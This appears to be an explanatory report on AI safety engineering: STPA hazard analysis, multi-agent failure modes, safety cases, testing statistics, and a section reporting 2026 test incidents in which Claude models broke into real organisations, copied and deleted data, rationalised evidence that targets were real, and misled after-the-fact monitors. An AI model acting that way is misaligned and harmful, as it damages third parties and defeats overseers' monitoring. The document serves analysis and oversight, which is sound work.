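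### Why actions are easier to list than causes

The prescription agent can do about eight things: read messages, search the record, look up dispensing history, run the checker, write an order, send it, reply to the patient and pass on a case. Each can fail in four ways, which gives about 32 combinations, and a small team could consider them all in a few days. Nobody could produce a similar list of what might go wrong among the billions of numbers in the language model, but the maker doesn't need one to block a bad order. An overlooked sentence, a strange date format and an outdated note can all lead the agent to order the same stopped drug, and one rule can block the order in all three cases.

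Utah already regulates partly in this way. Its agreement forbids the system from handling controlled substances, changing treatment plans or starting new prescriptions, as ACDIS reports in *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. An inspector can check each of these limits without knowing anything about the model.

Such limits do not address whether a permitted renewal is right for the patient. In early data from the trial, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, and in the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the figures came from physicians' own reports. Still, a control structure can reveal missing information before the agent handles its first patient, because the analysts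 have to write down what the agent needs to know for each command and where that information comes from.

The approach is weakest for "reply to the patient", because the reply is free text, where simple limits fail. "Gives advice that is dangerous for this patient" would be a correct entry in the table, but no simple program could recognise every sentence that fits that description.

### When several agents share the work

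Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote a guide for organisations that run several agents of their own. It comes from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and warns that a collection of safe agents isn't necessarily a safe collection of agents. The guide describes six failure modes, with invented examples:

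| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading errors | One agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K, and others order materials and book lorries to match |
| Communication failures | One agent reports that a substation is "stable", and another tells residents to use power as normal, which overloads it |
| Monoculture: agents share one weakness | Five fraud checkers built on the same model all miss the same scam |
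| Conformity | A panel of agents adopts the first one's marketing plan without challenging it |
| Poor grasp of what other agents know or will do | One agent stocks up for a surge in demand while another raises prices by 250%, and nobody buys |
| Conflicting goals | One agent splits orders into $9,999 purchases because another requires approval above $10,000 |

These are useful prompts for the step in STPA where analysts look for causes. The guide leaves out how severe each failure would be. It also doesn't cover agents that belong to other organisations, so the clinic itself would have to add the patient's own AI assistant to its control structure.

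Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, so that early mistakes do little damage. The agents first run in simplified simulations, then in a realistic but isolated copy of their working environment, then in a small pilot with extra supervision, and finally in full use with monitoring. If a stage gives different results from the previous one, the organisation should find out why before continuing.

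Much of the guide is about validity, or whether a test supports the conclusion someone draws from it. For example, a test might count how often agents express agreement when what matters is whether they coordinate well. Short simulations can miss behaviour that develops as agents adapt to one another. In pilots, extra human supervision can hide failures that appear once supervision is reduced. That warning applies to Utah, where physicians check every order in the first phase and only a small share in the last.

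The guide suggests multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. If an agent sent 2 wrong orders in 10,000 simulated requests and the factor were 5, the maker would plan for 10 wrong orders in 10,000 real requests. This is sensible, but the guide gives no formula for choosing the factor, and if the simulation produces no failures, the estimate is zero whatever the factor. The guide warns against treating an absence of observed failures as proof of safety, and recommends provoking rare failures in testing.

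### Letting a language model do the analysis

STPA is tedious, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. A language model has to fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why none applies. Ordinary software then checks the result for errors typical of language models, such as citing safety standards that don't exist or writing constraints too vague to test.

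The paper's main idea was to run STPA on the tool itself. This led to eight rules, such as keeping a log of every request to the model. A pair of strong models found all eight from a description of the tool, while a weaker pair found only three.

The choice of model mattered for ordinary systems too. For an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Both models are old, and a longer list isn't necessarily better, but a regulator who receives an automated analysis should know which model produced it. The regulator should also check the slots marked "not applicable" closely, because the tool gave that label to eight slots where another model's answer was cut off.

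In an early run, stricter instructions seemed to make the tool find more of the hazards in its own design, but the effect disappeared when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the experiment under controlled settings. They also point out that no safety engineers have independently scored the tool's analyses, so nobody knows how many important hazards it misses.

Other tools have similar problems. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, ten of them about STPA. Recurring faults in the models' output included missed rare hazards, duplicate entries and weak countermeasures. For medical devices, the paper recommends treating the output as candidates that experts check against the manufacturer's documents. That seems right, and it still saves work, because rejecting a bad suggestion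 takes less time than filling hundreds of slots by hand.

*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a more basic criticism of hazard analysis. Traditional methods start from a fixed list of functions, and the paper argues that such lists no longer work because people can ask a household robot for anything. In its example, a robot carrying hot soup brakes hard to avoid a playing child, and the soup spills and scalds the child. The paper's system breaks an instruction into its elements, looks up the physical properties of each, and has a language model work out how up to three of them could combine to cause harm. It expanded 48 starting situations into 365 hazardous scenarios.

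They are right about functions, but the robot's list of actions is still short. It can move, brake and grip, whatever its owner asks for. Open-ended instructions mostly add new contexts in which those actions are unsafe, and ARGOS can generate such contexts. The clinic could do the same by listing facts that can complicate a renewal, such as kidney disease, a recent pregnancy or a second doctor. Thirty facts would give 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. A language model could write a test message for each combination overnight, and a clinician could discard the impossible ones.

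### What the analysis can't supply

The result depends on the analysts, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that others with the same sources would plausibly find a different set of hazards. STPA makes analysts' judgements visible, so a reviewer can challenge them. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal way to search for causes, partly because beginners get stuck at that step and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Experience with the system also helps the analysis. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes a hospital team that began its analysis before any member had used the system, then continued through the first year of treatments and added what it learned. A regulator could ask the maker of a prescription agent to do the same.

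An analysis also goes out of date when the agent gets a new tool. Reid and colleagues write that adding a tool or rewording the instructions means "testing a different agent". If the clinic lets its agent message specialists directly, the analysts have to add that command and reconsider the old ones, because the agent now has another source of information about stopped drugs. If an agent finds tools by itself, its maker could block any that the analysis doesn't cover.

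STPA doesn't estimate how often anything will happen. Carlucci and colleagues gave up on probabilities for their coding agents because there was no record of past catastrophes to calculate from. A probability estimate can also mislead when the analysis behind it is wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

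But the maker can use the analysis to decide what to count. Once the order system blocks renewals of stopped drugs, its log records every attempt to renew one. Each attempt is a near miss that the clinic would not otherwise have noticed.

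## The 2026 test intrusions and an outside review of a company's risk report

Logs can also reveal failures that did reach the outside world. In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it had searched the records of 141,006 security tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, and published a long argument that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of that argument in October. The intrusions and the review show in unusual detail how much a leading developer knew about its models' failures.

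### Four break-ins during security tests

In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of data. The prompt said the model had no internet access. But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment had left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public products.

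In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes what happened:

| Model | What it did | How it handled signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Its written reasoning called the internet a simulation almost throughout |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | It accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
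| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | It checked, wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, and stopped after correcting this |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this run in depth |

Anthropic thinks all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to check it, so the damage was smaller than one might expect from the number. Anthropic found no sign that the models hid what they did or pursued anything beyond the exercise.

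The open connection was a human mistake, and in July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the company also told Congress they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a statement it later walked back. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault, for biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (continuing with a task even when this could cause harm). A regulator who closed the case after the first report would have recorded only the misconfiguration.

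The best evidence for the change of view comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 run. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions.

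The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It dropped its original route only when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Training the model to recognise real systems would therefore not have been enough, because it often went ahead even when it recognised them.

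Reminders also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the last message before a harmful step told it to stay within the named systems, but in 40% when the same reminder came three steps earlier. If this carries over to the clinic's prescription agent, an instruction at the start of a long case is weak protection, and the maker should test whether the agent still follows it many steps later.

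Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and didn't find a single cause. The behaviour has become less common in newer models, and the researchers have some evidence that this is partly due to additional alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend.

### One run in 23,500, or four in five

The three incidents in the July report involved six runs, according to TechSpot. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, a low rate that mostly reflects how seldom the triggering conditions came up. When Anthropic built a simulated test with a similar misconfiguration and no solution within the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

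Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of the simulated runs, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The runs therefore don't show how the models would act on the real internet. A test of the clinic's agent with fictional patients has the same problem if the agent can tell that the patients are fictional.

Even the count of incidents depends on how the records are searched. Anthropic's first scan missed a set of records with internet access, which included the fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records. A first filter flagged 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but in Anthropic's tests, automated monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because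 they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Monitors that block actions while a model is working caught such behaviour reliably.

### Would a hazard analysis have listed the combination?

Several conditions came together in these tests, and Anthropic or its partner could have known about each of them beforehand:

| Condition | Source | What people could have known |
|---|---|---|
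| The test network reached the internet | Test environment | Misconfigured networks are a common fault |
| The prompt ruled out internet access | Anthropic | The statement would be false whenever the isolation failed |
| The prompt didn't say which systems were in scope | Anthropic | Anyone could see this by reading it |
| The hacking safeguards were off | Anthropic | It turned them off on purpose |
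| The model explained away evidence | Model | Anthropic had reported milder cases |
| The model carried on despite possible harm | Model | Anthropic had reported milder cases |

In one of the milder cases, a model justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic therefore does not consider the intrusions a new kind of failure. Its tests before release still did not reveal the problem, because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope.

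The table looks more obvious in hindsight, because analysts working beforehand would have had a much longer list of conditions, most of them harmless. But STPA requires analysts to assume that safeguards fail, so a diligent team should have written down "the model attacks a real system because the isolation has failed". The team probably would not have predicted that a model would explain away evidence for more than a thousand steps, but it didn't need to. A program that checks before every run that no outside system is reachable would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the model's reasoning.

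The same mistake could happen with the clinic's prescription agent. Suppose the maker tests the agent on fictional patients, but someone has connected the test copy to a real pharmacy. The agent has been told that no order is real, so it keeps sending orders even as the pharmacy confirms that people have collected their tablets. An agent in daily use might also mistake a real patient with a strange record for a test case, which would be worse.

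Isolation doesn't help when a test needs the internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar test, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Nobody had misconfigured anything, which is strong evidence that the problem lay partly in the model. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

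CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also broken into another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three. Both developers confirmed the intrusions. On 30 September, METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee about patterns in such incidents across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Any company that now runs such a test has to treat a break-in at a real company as a known risk.

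### Arguing that a model is safe

A regulator can't tell from a list of incidents whether a model is safe enough. Someone has to connect the evidence to a conclusion. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

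For the prescription agent, the main claim might be "patients almost never receive a drug that a specialist has stopped". It could rest on three smaller claims:

1. The order system blocks any drug that the record doesn't list as active. The evidence is a test with 200 fictional patients.
2. Staff enter every specialist's letter within a day. The evidence is an audit of last year's letters.
3. The pharmacy doesn't refill stopped drugs automatically. The evidence is a written agreement and a monthly check.

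If the audit shows that one letter in ten waits a week, a reviewer can see at once which claim fails and that the main claim fails with it. This would be harder to see from a set of test results. But the author starts from the conclusion and may collect only evidence that supports it, so a safety case needs a critical outside reader.

Anthropic's risk reports come close to this form. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties the company might later impose on itself. It came out with an internal review and one by METR. The August 2026 report has 186 pages and covers February to July. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

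The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, seven of which fall into four groups:

| Claim, in simpler words | What kind of argument it is |
|---|---|
| 1. The models probably have no strong ability to act covertly | Limited capability |
| 2–4. Known misalignment should do little harm, and severe unknown misalignment is either very unlikely or should do little harm | Behaviour |
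| 5–6. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, though less reliably if a model were misaligned in everything it did | Safeguards |
| 7. The list of ways a catastrophe could happen is good enough | Completeness |

(The eighth is that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.)

Claim 7, which matters most for anything missing from the list, takes up about two pages, while claim 1 takes up nine. Length is a crude measure, but a regulator should expect more on whether the list is complete than on almost anything else.

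Claim 3 covers the worst case, a model with a severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects everything it does. The report calls this "very unlikely" based on four arguments, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, how Anthropic trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour.

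Combining weak arguments is reasonable if they are independent. Suppose each of the four would miss a severely misaligned model 30% of the time. All four would miss it about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴) if they are independent, but 30% of the time if the same weakness causes every miss. An obvious candidate for such a weakness is that a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them. Anthropic lists this among its report's limitations, and METR (2026) had already raised the problem in its review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6.

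### What METR could see, and what it concluded

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the document, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the argument was coherent but could not check the underlying data. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication.

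The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

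The case for a conclusion matters even to those who accept the conclusion, because a regulator needs a method that would give a different answer for a dangerous model. If Anthropic's method might have produced "low" for a dangerous model too, the rating adds little to what METR already thought about the models' capabilities. METR had made a similar criticism of the February report in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), where it wrote that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

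### Safe because it can't, or safe because it doesn't

An argument from limited capability, like a simple limit around an AI, doesn't depend on a list of failure modes. If a model can't run a months-long sabotage campaign without getting caught, it won't run one undetected, however training has shaped it.

A company making an argument from known behaviour accepts that its model could do the harm but argues that it doesn't. The argument has to rest on tests, monitoring and some understanding of what triggers bad behaviour, which is the characterisation that is hardest to produce. The intrusions weaken this kind of argument most. Anthropic learned from them that failures it already knew about could have much worse consequences than it had thought, and its tests had not predicted those consequences.

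The maker of the prescription agent can't rely on the agent being too weak to cause harm. Renewing a stopped drug takes one mistake and no particular skill, and a weaker model would probably make that mistake more often. The maker can still limit what the agent is allowed to do.

The argument also stops holding as models improve, possibly without anyone noticing. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of additional information from Anthropic. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already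 crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company whose argument relies on a model's limited capability should therefore name the ability that would invalidate the argument and a test hard enough to detect that ability.

A clean record can't fully replace either argument. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, partly because weeks of public use had brought no major incidents. Yet an early version of the same model had broken into outside systems during a test that January, and nobody knew until August. This doesn't contradict the record METR cited, because the intrusion happened in a test without safeguards rather than in public use. But a lack of known incidents is good evidence only if someone has searched the logs for them.

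### What the EU code and the White House Accord require

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits companies that sign it to much of this. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Meta declined to sign in 2025. The safety and security chapter applies only to makers of the most powerful models, who must always assess four risks, including loss of control and cyberattacks.

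Before such a model goes on the market, its maker must send the AI Office a report justifying in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, which is close to a safety case. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which an argument from limited capability needs. Independent outside evaluators must also assess the model, unless it is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is a concern because few organisations can do this work.

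In the United States, the commitments are newer and vaguer. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which is also voluntary, pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported that the White House said on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have common standards to audit against.

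An auditor's value depends largely on what it can see and publish. Anthropic has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. The first results under closer access came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

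METR therefore saw much more than it had for its October review, while the public could check less of its reasoning. Anthropic has a fair reason to keep information from competitors, but that reason doesn't apply to a regulator bound to confidentiality. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. If an auditor lacked that right, readers couldn't tell whether it had found little or wasn't allowed to report what it found.

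## How much testing supports a claimed failure rate

When an agent passes every test, an auditor still has to decide how low a failure rate that result supports. Suppose the maker of the clinic's prescription agent runs it on 3,000 realistic requests and finds no mistakes. The agent may never fail, or it may fail once in 2,000 requests on average and have passed by chance. The maker can calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be given that result.

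### What a clean test proves

If the agent fails with probability *p* on each request, it gets through *n* independent requests without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, 3,000 clean runs would be practically impossible. At 1 in 1,000, they would happen about 5% of the time. Statisticians often draw the line there and rule out every failure rate that would give a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the 95% upper bound:

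(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Possible failures in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 | 295,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

A test of 3,000 requests with no failures is compatible with 10,000 failures in 10 million requests, though the true number could also be zero. To claim a rate of one failure in 100,000, a maker needs 300,000 test requests with no failures.

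One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. A maker who sees one failure in 3,000 runs can claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 630, instead of 1 in 1,000. If the maker fixes the cause, supporting the 1 in 1,000 claim takes 3,000 new runs without a failure.

The result also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components instead of 95%. That changes the 3 to 0.7, so a maker could claim a failure rate about a quarter as high from the same test. A regulator should set the confidence level before testing begins.

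### Small errors over twenty steps

To renew one prescription, the agent may need 20 steps, such as opening a letter or calling the interaction checker. If each step fails independently with probability *p* and nothing corrects the error, the task fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰.

| Failures per step | Failures per 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.005% | 0.1% |

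If the maker tests each step separately on 3,000 cases and sees no failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000 per step, which allows failures in up to 2% of renewals. If it instead runs 3,000 complete renewals and sees no failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000 per renewal. Testing complete renewals can also reveal emergent failures.

The formula overestimates the failure rate of agents that correct themselves. Pitre's team found that most successful runs contain at least one error. The formula can also underestimate the failure rate, because the error rate may rise as a task gets longer. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 intrusion, a reminder to stay within the named systems lost much of its effect within three steps.

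### Hundreds of millions of miles

The same bound applies to hours and miles. The second-lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508 allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so a maker relying on tests alone would need 3 million hours, or about 340 years, without a dangerous failure. A hundred copies running at once could finish in about three and a half years, provided they ran under different conditions.

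Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company's cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

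Showing that the cars are *better* takes far longer. If they cause 20% fewer deaths, the company needs about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of proving it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance, which would take the fleet of 100 cars about 500 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so an 80% chance of proving a 20% improvement in injuries takes only 161 million miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this and similar models for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula, and it matters little for the 5 billion, since the cars would have caused about 43 deaths by then. It matters most for a new fleet with two or three fatal crashes, where a regulator should use exact multipliers such as the 4.7 and 6.3 above.

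Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just under RAND's minimum. Over that distance, human drivers would have caused about three deaths at the 2013 rate. If Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths, the company would be just short of showing that they are no deadlier than human drivers. With one death, it would need about 435 million miles.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes overall and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and differences this large take fewer miles to prove than RAND's 20%. However, Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. RAND's figure for human drivers covers every kind of road in the country, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

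### Why testing can't reach one failure in a billion hours

Aircraft makers face even stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. At that limit, testers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years on average to see one failure, or 10,000 copies at once for 114 years.

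Engineers had hoped that reliability growth models would shorten testing. They test a program until it fails, correct the fault, test again, and extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from six programs. For one program, testers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

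*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In data from a military-style command and control system, increasing the testing time almost 12-fold increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the most frequent faults first. The rarer faults that remain take longer to find, and removing them improves the program less. A correction can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

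Systems that rarely have to act are an exception if testers can run them much faster than in real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month could reach the aircraft target in 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. The prescription agent is closer to this case than to a flight computer, because a patient needs a renewal only a few times a year and a data centre can simulate thousands of requests at once.

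Someone still has to decide whether each answer was right. A maker could perhaps run 300,000 simulated renewals over a weekend, but a clinician who spent two minutes on each would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that cheap computing had made the number of tests less of an obstacle, so more depended on whether the test environment and the program that checks the answers were trustworthy.

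They also said that their earlier paper set no fixed limit on the failure rates testing can support, although it is commonly read as ruling out rates below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The lowest rate that testing can support depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. A regulator therefore shouldn't excuse the maker of an agent from measuring failure rates just because aircraft makers can't measure theirs.

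### What earlier evidence can add

Few makers start with no knowledge of their product, and Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to include what they know. An observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For someone who starts with no information at all, the chance of getting through another *t* requests after *t*₀ clean ones is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

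After 3,000 renewals without a failure, the agent has a 50% chance of completing the next 3,000 without one and a 9% chance of completing the next 30,000 without one.

Suppose that an earlier version of the agent handled 30,000 requests without a failure. If those count fully, the observer has 33,000 clean requests, and the chance of getting through the next 30,000 without a failure rises to 52%. If the versions differ so much that each old request should count as only a tenth of a new one, the chance is 17%. The result depends mostly on how similar the two versions are, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

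A company's track record helps less than one might expect. If all ten products made with its method have been reliable enough, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next one will be too. That leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the new product misses its target.

Careful development can support a different claim, namely that a program contains no relevant fault at all. Littlewood and Strigini call this the "probability of perfection" and think that good engineering practice is better evidence for it than for any particular failure rate. Consider the simple rule in the clinic's order system that blocks renewals of stopped drugs. Suppose reviewers are 90% sure that the code is perfect, and that a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 requests. A faulty version would pass 3,000 tests only 5% of the time, so after a clean test the chance that the code is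 faulty falls from 10% to about 0.6%:

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.006

Perfect code stays perfect whether it handles ten million requests or ten billion. This argument works only for programs simple enough that perfection is believable. Nobody could reasonably start out 90% sure that a language model never misreads a message, so the maker has to rely on testing for the model and can use the stronger argument for the rule around it.

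The worst shortcut is to multiply failure rates as if the failures were independent. A maker might measure one missed interaction in 1,000 for the agent and one in 1,000 for a second model that checks it, then claim one in a million for the pair. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. To claim one in a million, the maker has to test the pair together for 3 million runs without a failure.

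### The chance of a new kind of failure

A bound on the failure rate doesn't show whether the list of failure modes is complete. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a method for estimating how much is missing. If a maker has sorted *N* failures into kinds, and *f*₁ of these kinds have appeared exactly once, then the chance that the next failure is of a kind not yet on the list is about

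*f*₁ / *N*

To see why, we can treat each failure in the collection in turn as the last to arrive. It would have been new only if the collection held no other failure of its kind, so the share of failures that would have been new is *f*₁/*N*.

Suppose the maker of the prescription agent has collected 500 failures, and 12 kinds have appeared only once. The missing failure modes in *U* then account for an estimated 12/500, or 2.4%, of failures. If the agent fails in one request out of 200, 10 million requests will contain about 50,000 failures, and about 1,200 of them will be of kinds that aren't on the current list. The estimate is also the slope at the end of the saturation curve, but it gives a regulator a number instead of a line that looks flat.

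The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 such kinds, and the true share could by chance be 1% or 4%. It also doesn't measure how many kinds are missing or how much harm they do, so the 1,200 failures could be anything from misspelt greetings to fatal overdoses.

The estimate is also easy to manipulate. A maker who merges "misread date in a letter" and "misread date in a lab report" into "misread date" removes two kinds that each appeared only once, which lowers the estimate without changing the agent. Deleting rare labels, as Pitre's team did to keep its catalogue tidy, has the same effect. The regulator would have to ask for the labels from before any merging or deletion, and for the rule used to decide when two failures were the same kind.

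### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A language model that handles a message correctly once may still fail on it one time in 50. To get more information from a small test, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure how likely each message is to cause a failure. They do this by running the message many times or by calculating the probability of a particular bad answer. They then extrapolate from the riskiest messages to a larger number of messages.

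Let *q* be the failure probability of the riskiest message one would expect among *n* messages. Jones and colleagues found that −log *q* shrinks roughly as a power of *n*, so the points form a straight line on suitable axes. They fit the line to the ten riskiest messages in the test and extend it. With invented numbers, in which −log *q* halves for every tenfold increase in messages, the forecast looks like this:

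| Messages | Failure probability of the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 14% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 37% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 61% | Forecast |

A maker who ran each of the 1,000 messages once could easily have seen no failure. Even then, the forecast would be that, among 100,000 patients' messages, at least one will probably make the agent fail more than half the time.

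In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and forecast how likely the riskiest request was to produce one specific harmful answer. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have missed by far more. Underestimates give a maker false confidence. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests.

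A smaller experiment, closer to real use, counted any answer that contained a key piece of dangerous information, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which would give it more power or protect it from shutdown. None of the instructions in the initial tests made the model more likely to choose that action than the other. The researchers used those tests to forecast how often instructions in a larger set would do so. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

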